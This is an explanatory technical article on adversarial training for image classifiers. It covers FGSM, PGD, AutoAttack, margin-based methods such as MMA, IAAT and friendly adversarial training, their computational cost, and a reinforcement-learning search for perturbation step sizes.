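# Cutting the cost of finding near-boundary adversarial examples during adversarial training

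## Adversarial training and examples near the decision boundary

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images into classes. During training, an algorithm alters each image slightly to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image with its original label.

Most versions of adversarial training allow the same amount of alteration for every image. Some adjust the amount for each image so that the altered image lands close to the decision boundary, where the network's answer switches from one class to another. Finding the right amount takes extra computation in every training step. In *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training*, Nie, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce that computation by training a second, small network to guide the search. Even without a search, adversarial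 training takes two to ten times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Nie and colleagues.

### Adversarial examples and attacks

An adversarial example is an input that differs very little from a natural one but that the network gets wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard illustration, in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that people can't tell apart from the first.

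Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each image, they searched for the smallest change, measured by its Euclidean length, that would make a network output a chosen wrong label, and they found a barely visible one for every image they tried. The direction of the change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, networks still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly make them out, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

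Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why. Take a linear model with n weights of average magnitude m, and shift every input feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. No feature moves by more than ε, but the output moves by εmn, and an image has a great many pixels. If neural networks behave in a roughly linear way, the same trick should work on them, with the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. (The loss is a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and its gradient measures how fast it rises as each pixel changes.) This yields the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

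x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The radius ε is the largest change the attack may make to any pixel. FGSM computes one gradient, so it is fast enough to run on every training image. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, an MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images.

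Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the radius that causes the highest loss, and in the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep that loss small. A network that kept the inner maximum low on every image would resist every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented.

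Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training has to approximate it. FGSM is a one-step approximation, and would be exact if the loss were linear. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient at each point it reaches:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π moves the result back within the radius whenever a step overshoots it. When the radius limits the change to each pixel, the projection clips each pixel's change to that limit. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. PGD with n steps, called PGD-n, takes n gradient computations for each weight update.

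### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Papers commonly report it for attacks such as PGD-10 and PGD-20, at a stated radius. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255, or 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel brightness.

Such a figure is always an upper estimate, since an image that survives one attack may fall to another. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced much of the error in PGD figures to the fixed step size, which doesn't suit every network, and to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to step in.

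Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Square Attack uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

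### The margin and the confidence gap

There are two ways to express how close an image lies to the decision boundary. The margin is a distance in the space of images:

d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ such that the network misclassifies x + δ

This is the definition in *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), where MMA stands for max-margin adversarial. They call the δ that attains the minimum the shortest successful perturbation. The margin is zero for an image the network already misclassifies. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* that computing the margin exactly is intractable for a deep network. In practice, researchers run an attack designed to find a short successful perturbation and use its length as an upper bound on the margin.

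The confidence gap is a difference between probabilities:

gap(x′) = p(y | x′) − max over i ≠ y of p(i | x′)

Nie and colleagues define relative distance as a network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If the network scores an altered picture of a deer 0.50 for deer and 0.43 for horse, the next highest class, the relative distance is 0.07. It is zero on the decision boundary and negative beyond it. Nie and colleagues count a search as successful when it ends with a relative distance between 0 and 0.1.

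The gap takes a single evaluation of the network to compute, whereas the margin takes a search. But the gap is a rough guide to distance. Nie and colleagues observed that, under steps of equal size, confidence changes more and more sharply as the image nears the boundary, and that the pattern depends on the data and the network. A gap of 0.1 may therefore correspond to quite different pixel distances on two images. Nie and colleagues also measured the change in confidence only along the direction of the gradient's sign, and the nearest part of the boundary may lie in another direction.

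### Inside, on, or past the boundary

Three training methods aim at slightly different places, and it is easy to run them together.

Nie and colleagues aim just inside the boundary. Their altered image is one that the network still classifies correctly, though only barely.

MMA training aims for the point where the shortest successful perturbation reaches the decision boundary, but in practice it can stop short of it. Ding and colleagues found that the gradients of their original loss, which compares the correct class with only its strongest rival, were unstable, so they replaced it with a smooth loss that sums over all the rivals. A short calculation shows that the smooth loss is zero where the correct class has a probability of exactly one half. That point is on the boundary if a single rival has the other half, but if two rivals have 0.3 and 0.2, the confidence gap is 0.2 and the image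 is still inside the boundary, further in than the band that Nie and colleagues accept.

Friendly adversarial training (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020, *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*) aims for altered images just past the decision boundary. It looks for the image with the lowest loss among those that the network misclassifies by at least a small margin ρ. With the cross-entropy loss, the most probable wrong class must have at least e^ρ times the probability of the correct class. The method approximates such an image by running PGD and stopping at the first misclassification or a set number of steps later. If PGD never causes a misclassification, the method keeps the last point, so an image far from the boundary receives the full-strength attack.

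### Why train there

The usual motive is accuracy on ordinary images. According to Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, adversarial training can reduce that accuracy by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They attribute the loss to using the same radius for every image. For example, one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird can be changed into a plausible deer within a radius of 8/255. A network that learned to answer "bird" throughout that radius would misclassify some real deer. Other images are far from any boundary, so a larger radius would not cause this problem.

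Zhang and colleagues also argue that PGD run to its last step can move an image deep into another class's region, so that the network has to learn to separate images that overlap. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of one of its later layers. The two classes were heavily mixed under PGD-20 but stayed mostly apart when PGD was stopped at the first misclassification. Liang and colleagues trained a series of networks at increasing uniform radii and found that the gains in robust accuracy shrank while accuracy on clean images kept falling, roughly as expected if a larger radius overshoots on more images.

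### What a fixed radius does to the margin

Ding and colleagues have a more formal argument, which concerns robustness itself. Take as the loss the highest rival score minus the score of the correct class, so that it is negative inside the boundary and zero on it. Let ρ be the highest loss within the radius ε before an update of the weights, and suppose the update works, so that the highest loss within ε drops below ρ. Then the shortest perturbation that pushes the loss up to ρ is at least as long after the update as before. Call its length s. How s relates to the margin depends on the radius:

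- If ε is smaller than the margin, the network is right everywhere within the radius and ρ is at most zero. On the way out from the image the loss passes ρ before it reaches zero, so s is a lower bound on the margin, and training raises that lower bound.
- If ε equals the margin, ρ is zero and s is the margin itself.
- If ε is larger than the margin, ρ is at least zero and the loss reaches ρ only at or beyond the boundary. Training then raises an upper bound, and the margin underneath it may go up or down.

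Their one-dimensional picture illustrates the last case. The input is a single number, and a curve shows the loss rising as the perturbation grows. The margin is the point where the curve crosses zero. If it crosses at 3 and training uses a radius of 8 (numbers chosen only for illustration), an update lowers the curve at 8. The new curve might cross zero at 4, which is a gain, or it might rise at small perturbations and cross at 2. The loss at 8 can fall by the same amount either way. The reason for training on the boundary is that lowering the curve at 3, where it crossed zero, would have to move the crossing further out.

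Even in the favourable case, where ε is below the margin, a successful update guarantees only that the new margin still exceeds ε. The old margin already exceeded ε, so the update could shrink the margin towards ε. The argument also assumes that the attack finds the true maximum of the loss within the radius, which PGD only approximates.

Still, the results match the predictions reasonably well. Training on CIFAR-10 with a fixed radius of 24/255 gave about 11% accuracy on clean images, hardly better than guessing among ten classes. When Ding and colleagues instead increased the radius from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training set), clean accuracy was 58%.

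They also measured margins directly, using a 1,000-step attack to estimate them for 500 random CIFAR-10 training images after every epoch. They did this for one network trained with a fixed radius and one trained with MMA. In both networks, most margins started near zero, and the average margin grew during training. By the end, 37.8% of the images still had margins below 0.05 under fixed-radius training, compared with 20.4% under MMA. Some other margins in the fixed-radius network had meanwhile grown beyond the training radius, so the extra robustness had gone to images that were already safe.

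The direction of this result is convincing, but I would not rely on its size. The margins are Euclidean distances, not the largest change to any pixel. The fixed radius was 2.5, five times the Euclidean radius at which Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 models, so the comparison was made in the range where the theory predicts that a fixed radius will do badly. Even under MMA, a fifth of the images stayed almost on the boundary.

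### The case against

Examples near the boundary are by construction weaker than the worst case. The min-max guarantee depends on low loss at the most damaging point within the radius. If the radius is 8/255 and training stops at a boundary 3/255 away, training does not directly cover perturbations between 3/255 and 8/255, which a real attacker may use.

There is some evidence of this drawback. The method of Balaji and colleagues, which gives each image its own radius, raised the clean accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 83.2% to 87.3% but lowered robust accuracy by about one point. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 50.9% to 61.5% at an attack radius of 4/255 but fell from 35.8% to 22.7% at 16/255. Nie and colleagues concede that PGD still explores the space of adversarial examples more broadly than their own method does. Results from AutoAttack are another reason for caution. It cut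 the robust accuracy of an MMA model from the reported 47.18% to 41.44%, nearly twice the three-point drop for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues' partial answer is that as the network grows more robust, PGD needs more steps to push an image across the boundary, so the training examples automatically become stronger. This helps with images whose margins grow, but does little for images that stay close to the boundary throughout training, which are the ones the weaker attack was meant for.

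### A radius that keeps moving

If one accepts the trade, the right radius for an image is close to its margin, which varies a great deal between images and changes during training. A network's predictions are random at the start of training, so margins measured then mean very little. For this reason, Balaji and colleagues use a uniform radius for roughly the first ten epochs on CIFAR-10. Later, the boundary shifts with every update, partly because training pushes it away from the images. A radius that was right in one epoch may be too small in the next, or too large if the boundary has moved closer.

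The search has to be repeated each time an image is used in training, although MMA training starts from the perturbation length it found for that image last time. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Nie and colleagues train for 40 epochs, so one training run can involve up to two million searches. Each search may need several evaluations of the network.

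## How the usual searches work and what they cost

The compute needed for two million searches depends on how many times each one runs the network and whether it needs gradients, which take the most compute.

### Counting passes

A forward pass computes the network's class scores for an image. A backward pass works back from the loss through every layer to compute gradients. Each layer needs two gradients, one for its weights and one for its input, and each takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass. It is therefore reasonable to count a forward pass as 1 unit and a backward pass as about 2. The totals below use this rule to estimate the computation for one image in one epoch. They leave out the occasional forward pass that a method uses to check a prediction.

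Ordinary training takes 3 units of compute per image, for one forward and one backward pass. Training on FGSM examples takes 6, because the attack needs its own gradient. In PGD-10 training, the ten attack steps take 30 units and the weight update takes 3, for a total of about 33, or eleven times as much as ordinary training.

The rule somewhat overestimates the compute an attack needs. An attack changes only the image, so careful code can skip the weight gradients and reduce a PGD step from 3 units to about 2. PGD-10 training would then take about 23 units.

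A line search tries different perturbation sizes along one fixed direction. Each try takes one forward pass, because the search needs only the network's scores for the altered image. It therefore helps to use gradients only to choose the direction, and forward passes to choose how far to go.

### Fixed steps along the gradient's sign

The simplest search, as Nie and colleagues describe it, computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses its sign as the direction. It then moves in equal steps. If the network still classifies the image correctly after a step, the search steps forward again, and if not, it steps back. The gradient takes 3 units of computation and each step takes 1.

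The step size is hard to choose. Once the search crosses the boundary, it alternates between the same two points until it runs out of tries. With a large step, both points may be far from the boundary, while a small step takes many evaluations to reach it. Confidence also changes fastest close to the boundary, so a step that is sensible at the start of the search is too large at the end.

Nie and colleagues present the fixed-step search as the general procedure of earlier work, but none of the three published methods described below follows it exactly, because all three use PGD instead of a single fixed gradient. The fixed-step search is better treated as a simple baseline.

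### A worked example

An invented example shows how the line searches differ. Suppose there are only two classes. The network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Let z be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other, and suppose that it falls steadily as the perturbation grows:

z = 8.3 − 40ε

ε is the perturbation size on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With two classes, the confidence gap is exactly tanh(z/2). The boundary is at ε = 0.2075, where z is zero. A hit is a search that ends with a confidence gap between 0 and 0.1, which in this example means an ε between 0.2025 and 0.2075, a band only 0.005 wide.

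As z falls at a constant rate, the confidence gap shrinks slowly at first and then quickly. It starts at 0.9995 and is still 0.82 at ε = 0.15, but it drops to 0.50 at ε = 0.18 and 0.15 at ε = 0.20. Softmax alone can therefore produce the sharp change near the boundary that Nie and colleagues observed, even if the network's scores change steadily.

Steps of 0.03 take the search to 0.18, where the gap is 0.50, and then to 0.21, where the network is already wrong. Steps of 0.01 take it to 0.20, where the gap of 0.15 is still too large, and then to 0.21. Both searches jump over the band and then go back and forth across it. The step must be no larger than the band to guarantee that the search lands inside. With steps of 0.005, the search lands in the band at 0.205, on its 41st step.

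Bisection starts from an interval with the network right at one end and wrong at the other. It tests the midpoint and keeps the half that still contains the boundary. Between 0 and 0.3 it goes like this:

| Evaluation | ε | z | Confidence gap | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 0.82 | 0.15 to 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.225 | −0.7 | −0.34 | 0.15 to 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.1875 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.1875 to 0.225 |
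| 4 | 0.20625 | 0.05 | 0.025 | a hit |

The fourth evaluation was a little lucky. The interval is 60 times as wide as the band, so six halvings are enough to make it narrower than the band, wherever the boundary lies.

Bisection needs an upper end for its interval, and Nie and colleagues object that a good one is hard to choose. In this example, an interval from 0 to 1 delays the hit only to the sixth evaluation, since doubling the interval adds about one halving. Setting the upper end too low is worse. With an interval from 0 to 0.2, the search converges to 0.2, where the gap is still 0.15, and never gets a hit.

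Bisection uses only whether the network is right or wrong at each point, while linear interpolation also uses the size of z. At ε = 0, z is 8.3, which was already computed in the forward pass for the gradient. At 0.15, z is 2.3. A straight line through these two points reaches zero at 0.2075, so the third evaluation is on the boundary. A careful program would aim slightly short, say at 0.205, to avoid ending on the wrong side through rounding. After the 3 units for the gradient, interpolation takes 2 more units, bisection takes 4, and the search in steps of 0.005 takes 41.

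Using logits for the interpolation matters. The confidence gaps at the same two points are 0.9995 and 0.82, and a line through them would put the boundary at a distance of about 0.82, nearly four times too far away.

### Why real networks are less obliging

Interpolation works well in this example because z is a straight line. In a real network, z may bend, for instance because the strongest rival class can change along the way. Suppose z falls by 20 per unit of ε up to 0.15, where a second rival overtakes the first, and by 60 per unit after that. The evaluations at 0 and 0.15 now give 8.3 and 5.3, and a line through them reaches zero at 0.415, while the true boundary is at about 0.238.

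Bisection between 0 and 0.3 still works here, but it needs seven evaluations because the steeper slope makes the band narrower. Interpolation also recovers if the search tries the upper end of the interval whenever its guess falls outside the interval. It then evaluates 0.3, draws a new line from 0.15 to 0.3, and reaches the boundary on its fourth evaluation, counting the one at zero. This safeguard is easy to write. Nie and colleagues compared their method with fixed steps and bisection, but not with interpolation.

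Other complications affect every line search:

- The slope of z differs from image to image, and so does the width of the band. At a slope of 400 instead of 40, the band would be 0.0005 wide.
- With more than two classes, the confidence gap is tanh(z/2) multiplied by the combined probability of the two leading classes. If other classes share much of the probability, the gap can fall below 0.1 while the logits are still some way apart.
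- A pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white. As ε grows, more pixels reach these limits and stop changing, so the path bends.
- The network's answer can change to a wrong class and back again as ε increases. Bisection then finds one of the crossings, which need not be the nearest.
- The line may not cross the boundary at all within the allowed range. No rule for choosing ε can help then, and the search needs a new direction.

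On MNIST, Nie and colleagues' bisection failed to find an example in the band for about 15% of the digits, even with up to ten evaluations per digit.

### PGD followed by bisection

MMA training deals with the choice of direction by running PGD before the line search. Ding and colleagues process each batch as follows:

1. Run the network on the unaltered images and set aside those it misclassifies. The network trains on these as they are, without a search.
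2. For each remaining image, look up the perturbation length that the search found for it last time.
3. Run PGD within a radius of that length. On CIFAR-10, PGD takes ten steps, each a quarter of the radius.
4. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation and discard its length.
5. If the network misclassifies the PGD example, bisect between zero and the length of the perturbation. If the network still gets it right, bisect between that length and a fixed cap.
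6. After ten halvings, store the new length for the next epoch.

The network then trains on the unaltered images and on the perturbed ones whose margin is still below a chosen threshold. The cap is 1.05 times this threshold, so an image for which the search finds no boundary ends up with a length just above the threshold and drops out of the perturbed set.

An image that goes through the whole procedure takes about 46 units of compute: 30 for the PGD steps, 10 for the halvings and 6 for updates on two versions of the image. This is about 40% more than PGD-10 training. The average is lower because a misclassified image takes only 3 units. If the network classifies 80% of the images correctly, the average is at most about 37 units.

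The bisection accounts for only 10 of the 46 units. A line search that needed no evaluations would reduce the computation in MMA training by less than a quarter, so any larger reduction has to come from the PGD steps.

Even the 10 units seem more than necessary. The highest threshold Ding and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 was 32/255, so the interval is never wider than 33.6 brightness levels, and ten halvings narrow it to about 0.03 of a level. Seven would narrow it to about a quarter of a level. The last three seem to add little, because PGD's direction only approximates the shortest one. Since MMA always makes ten halvings, setting the upper end too high reduces precision without adding evaluations, so the objection of Nie and colleagues matters less here than their description suggests.

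#### Starting from last epoch's margin

The stored length is useful for setting PGD's radius, because the direction PGD finds depends on the radius. It does not shorten the bisection. If the radius is much larger than the margin, the point of highest loss may be deep inside another class, in a direction that crosses the boundary far from the image. Scaling that perturbation down then gives one that is longer than necessary. If the radius is much too small, PGD searches only close to the image and may miss a nearby boundary in another direction. A radius close to the margin avoids both problems, and last epoch's result is the best available guess at the margin.

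The guess is somewhat out of date because the network goes through about 350 weight updates between two visits to the same image. (Ding and colleagues train on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128 and keep the other 5,000 for monitoring.) If the network misclassifies the image on one visit, the method does not search, and the stored length becomes older still. The next search corrects a bad guess. For example, if the margin has doubled since the last visit, PGD fails to fool the network, the bisection searches upwards to the cap, and the corrected length is stored for the next epoch. In the first epoch there is no earlier result, so the search starts from a preset length.

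#### Why the clean images matter to the search

MMA's training on unaltered images, which takes 3 units, also helps the search. When Ding and colleagues trained on perturbed images alone, the loss became very flat around each image, and PGD had trouble reaching the boundary.

They measured the effect by adding transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made for other networks. For the network trained without the clean term, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 53.7% under direct PGD attacks alone and 46.3% with transfer attacks added. PGD had evidently missed many adversarial examples, even though an attack aimed directly at a network should normally do better than a transfer attack. With one third of the loss on clean images and two thirds on perturbed ones, the gap shrank from 7.4 to 3.0 percentage points. A search that misses such examples during training will overestimate margins, and the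 network will train on perturbations longer than the shortest ones that fool it.

### A stored radius that moves once per epoch

Instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), the method of Balaji and colleagues, also stores a radius for every image. Once per epoch, it tests whether the radius is too large or too small and adjusts it slightly, rather than trying to locate the boundary within a single epoch.

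Balaji and colleagues describe the test in two ways, which require different amounts of compute. In their prose, the method attacks the image with PGD at the image's current radius. If the attack fools the network, the radius goes down by a fixed amount γ, and otherwise it goes up by γ. Training needs this attack anyway, so the search adds almost no compute and the total stays at about 33 units.

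Their pseudocode is more elaborate. Let r be the radius stored for the image.

1. Attack the image with PGD at radius r + γ. If the network still gets it right, propose r + γ.
2. If not, attack it at radius r. If the network gets it right this time, propose r.
3. If both attacks succeed, propose r − γ without testing it.
4. Set the new radius to 0.9r plus 0.1 times the proposal.

The method then runs PGD once more, at the new radius, to make the training example. With PGD-10, the total is about 63 units for an image that passes the first test and about 93 for one that does not, roughly two to three times the computation of PGD-10 training. Some of this computation is avoidable, because when the method proposes r, the radius stays the same and the last attack repeats one it has just made.

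The smoothing in the fourth step makes the radius change slowly. On CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9 brightness levels, so the radius can change by at most 0.19 levels per epoch. The average radius rose from 8 to about 11, which takes at least 16 epochs. MMA can make the same correction in one epoch. But the smoothing also keeps a single misleading attack from changing the radius much, whereas MMA would use that attack's result without smoothing.

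IAAT takes one step of fixed size per epoch, so a smaller step doesn't add any passes, but it makes the radius lag further behind the boundary. Nie and colleagues criticise the fixed step because they say a small one requires too many calculations, which would be true of a search that took all its steps at once.

Because the radii move slowly, the warm-up, an initial period with a uniform radius, also becomes more important. Radii that shrank while the network was still easy to fool would need many epochs to recover. The warm-up uses a radius of 8/255 for 5 or 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and 16/255 for 30 epochs on ImageNet. For the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks, it raised accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack from 41.1% to 46.5% and reduced clean accuracy from 92.6% to 90.7%. In the same comparison on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, it raised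 robust accuracy from 13.7% to 24.4% and reduced clean accuracy from 75.5% to 68.8%. Such large effects from a few epochs suggest that a method with stored radii depends a good deal on their starting values.

To save computation on ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues used only 10 steps of PGD in the tests, though they made the training examples with 30. By the counting rule, this takes about 123 or 153 units per image, against 93 for ordinary training with 30-step PGD. A 10-step attack fails more often than a 30-step one, so the radii will tend to come out too large. Balaji and colleagues also kept every radius at or above 4/255. Training the smallest of their three networks took 92 hours on 64 GPUs, but they give no comparable time for training with a fixed radius, so it is unclear how much of this the search added.

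### Stopping PGD early

MMA and IAAT add a search to PGD. Friendly adversarial training stops PGD early, so it can use less compute than PGD training with a fixed number of steps.

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues runs PGD for at most K steps and stops it τ steps after the first misclassification, so τ = K gives ordinary PGD. Before each step, it checks whether the network misclassifies the current example. This check requires no additional pass, because the same output is used to compute either PGD's next gradient or the weight update.

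Each step that PGD skips saves 3 units. With K = 10 and τ = 0, an image that the network misclassifies before any attack takes 3 units, one that needs four steps takes 15, and one that PGD does not push across the boundary takes the full 33.

Zhang and colleagues measured the saving by counting the backward passes used to make adversarial examples, averaged over all CIFAR-10 training images in each epoch. They tested three networks, ranging from eight layers to 34, with τ from 0 to 3. Early stopping needed fewer backward passes than the fixed K in every case, and a smaller τ needed fewer still. With early stopping, the number of passes rises as the network becomes more robust, with a small jump each time the learning rate drops, at epochs 60 and 90, so the saving shrinks as training progresses.

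The method's compute also has a floor, because it uses the full amount on every image that survives the attack. For example, if half the training images survive ten steps of PGD and the other half need three steps on average, the mean compute is 22.5 units, a saving of about a third. If three quarters survive, the saving falls to about a sixth.

Stopping the search early saves computation, but it could make the network less robust. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained two networks with every value of τ from 0 to 10. Clean accuracy fell as τ rose, while robust accuracy increased at first but levelled off at around τ = 2. After the first few steps past the boundary, further steps used computation and reduced clean accuracy without visibly improving robustness, at least against the attacks they used, which did not include AutoAttack.

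Early-stopped PGD resembles the fixed-step method, but it computes a new gradient at every step. The step size limits the precision of both. In these experiments a step was 0.007, or about 1.8 brightness levels, so the final image may be almost two levels past the boundary. That is acceptable for friendly adversarial training, which uses examples that the network misclassifies. A method that aims just inside the boundary could use the last image that the network classified correctly, but that image might be almost two levels short of the boundary.

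#### Counting steps as a measure of distance

The number of steps PGD needs to fool the network is also a rough measure of the margin, and *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) puts it to another use. In this method PGD always runs all K steps and the network trains on the final, full-strength example. Along the way, the program counts the steps κ at which the network is still right, and it gives images with a low count more weight in the training loss:

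w = (1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2

With λ = 0, an image that the network already misclassifies has a weight close to 1. An image that the network first misclassifies after half the steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that it still classifies correctly after all the steps has a weight close to zero. The program then rescales the weights so that they add up to one in each batch.

This takes the same 33 units as PGD-10 training, but it gives more weight to images near the boundary without a search. It also avoids the main objection to training near the boundary, which was that it weakens the examples. The count is uninformative early in training, so all images can have equal weight at first, much as in the warm-up of IAAT.

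MMA runs all of its PGD steps whether or not the network makes a mistake, and the misclassification only determines where bisection is applied. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* groups MMA with friendly adversarial training as methods that stop PGD at a misclassification, which is misleading for estimating compute.

### From passes to hours

Halving the number of passes does not usually halve training time, because a GPU processes all the images in a batch together. In PGD-10 training, every image gets ten rounds before the weights are updated. When searches can end early, they finish at different times, and the weights cannot be updated until the last search ends.

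A large batch nearly always contains at least one slow image. If 5% of images need all ten steps, the chance that a batch of 128 contains none of them is 0.95^128, or about one in 700. Almost every batch will therefore run for ten steps, even if the average number of steps per image is low.

A programmer can handle the finished images in two ways. The simpler is to leave them in the batch and ignore any further changes to them. The GPU then does as much work as it would without early stopping, so this saves no time. The other is to remove them after each round, so that later rounds process fewer images. This saves time, but less than the pass count suggests, because a handful of small images can't keep a GPU's thousands of arithmetic units busy, and starting each round takes some time regardless of how many images are left.

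In an invented example, each round has a fixed overhead equal to the time needed to process 32 images. All 128 images take part in the first two rounds, 64 in the next two, and 8 in the last six. Early stopping reduces the total number of steps across all images from 1,280 to 432, or by 66%. Measured in units of the time needed to process one image, the total time falls from 1,600 to 752, or by 53%. The last six rounds contain only a ninth of the steps but take almost a third of the time.

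The leftover images also cannot be held for the next batch, because updating the network's weights changes the boundary that the search was meant to find.

MMA always makes ten halvings. Some of the evaluations are unnecessary, but this is partly offset by keeping the images together, so the program doesn't have to sort them between rounds. IAAT falls in between, because only the images that fail the first test need a second one.

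The time per pass also varies. Balaji and colleagues generated their ImageNet attacks in 16-bit arithmetic, which GPUs generally run faster than the usual 32-bit arithmetic. This reduces the total time without changing the number of passes.

Pass counts are still the better basis for comparing algorithms, because they don't depend on the hardware or the programmer's skill. Nie and colleagues compare searches this way, using the total number of evaluations, but the total doesn't show how the evaluations are spread over the images. A search that finishes most images in two evaluations and a few in ten will have a low total, but on a GPU it may take longer than one that needs exactly four for every image.

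## Choosing the step size with reinforcement learning

A fixed step is either too long near the boundary or too short far from it. Nie and colleagues therefore train a small network to set the length of each step. The direction is the sign of the gradient at the original image, as in the fixed-step search. The network is meant to take long steps while the classifier is confident in the correct class and short ones when the confidence gap has shrunk. A step can also go backwards if the previous one crossed the boundary.

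Nie and colleagues believe they were the first to use reinforcement learning to search for examples close to the boundary. The claim is narrow, because adjustable step sizes were not new in adversarial training. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) reports an MNIST experiment that replaced PGD's constant step size with a backtracking line search, which starts with a long step and shortens it by a fixed factor until the loss rises by enough. This made PGD a stronger attack and lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network by a further 1.2%. That line search is designed to raise the loss, whereas Nie and colleagues' search is designed to stop at a particular confidence gap.

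### The reinforcement learning it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program receives a description of its situation, called the state, and outputs an action. It then receives a numerical reward and a new state. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, here a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, which here is one search on one image. Later rewards count for slightly less. Nie and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% of its value.

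Soft actor-critic, a general-purpose algorithm for problems with continuous actions, trains the policy. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates the total reward if the program takes a given action in a given state and then follows the policy. The algorithm improves the critic by comparing its estimates with the rewards received, and improves the actor by shifting it towards actions with high estimates.

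OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic*, a guide to the algorithm, describes the modern version, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates. This counteracts a tendency to overestimate. Each critic learns to match the following target:

target = r + γ · [ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α · log π(a′ | s′) ]

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the new state, and a′ an action drawn from the current policy π in that state. Q₁ and Q₂ are slowly updated copies of the two critics. When the search ends, there is no next state, so the target is r.

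The last term, a bonus for entropy, makes the method "soft". Entropy measures how random the policy's actions are, and the temperature α sets the bonus's weight relative to the reward. Without the bonus, training might converge early to a mediocre rule, such as always moving by the same amount, without exploring better ones.

For each state, the policy outputs the centre and width of a bell curve. The program draws a number from the curve and squeezes it into the allowed range of actions. After training, it normally uses the centre instead of a random draw. The algorithm also stores past steps in a buffer and trains on random batches of them, so it can reuse each evaluation of the classifier many times. Nie and colleagues use a buffer of a million steps and batches of 512.

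Nie and colleagues chose soft actor-critic because they consider it stable and insensitive to most of its settings. The temperature is an exception. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) report that a poor choice of temperature can severely harm their original version of the algorithm, so they added a procedure that adjusts the temperature automatically. Nie and colleagues cite the original version and list no temperature among their settings.

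### State, action and reward

The state consists of four numbers:

- the classifier's probability for the correct class
- its highest probability for any other class
- the total perturbation so far, ε_total
- the most recent step, ε_last

The first two numbers give the confidence gap. At the start of a search, the last two are zero.

The action is the next step, a single number that the algorithm adds to ε_total. The altered image is then x + ε_total · sign(gradient), and one forward pass through the classifier gives the two new probabilities.

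During early exploration, Nie and colleagues draw random steps between −8/255 and 16/255, or about −0.031 to 0.063 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In the version that OpenAI describes, such random actions cover the whole range of valid ones, so the trained policy probably has the same limits. If so, its largest forward step is twice the size of its largest backward step.

The reward depends on the confidence gap L after the step:

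- If L is in the target band, the reward is a positive constant P.
- Otherwise the reward is −1 / (1 + e^(−|L|)).

The program receives a penalty for every miss. Nie and colleagues chose this design to avoid the common problem of sparse rewards, where the program gets no useful signal until it succeeds. The target band can lie on both sides of the boundary, but in their experiments it runs from 0 to 0.1.

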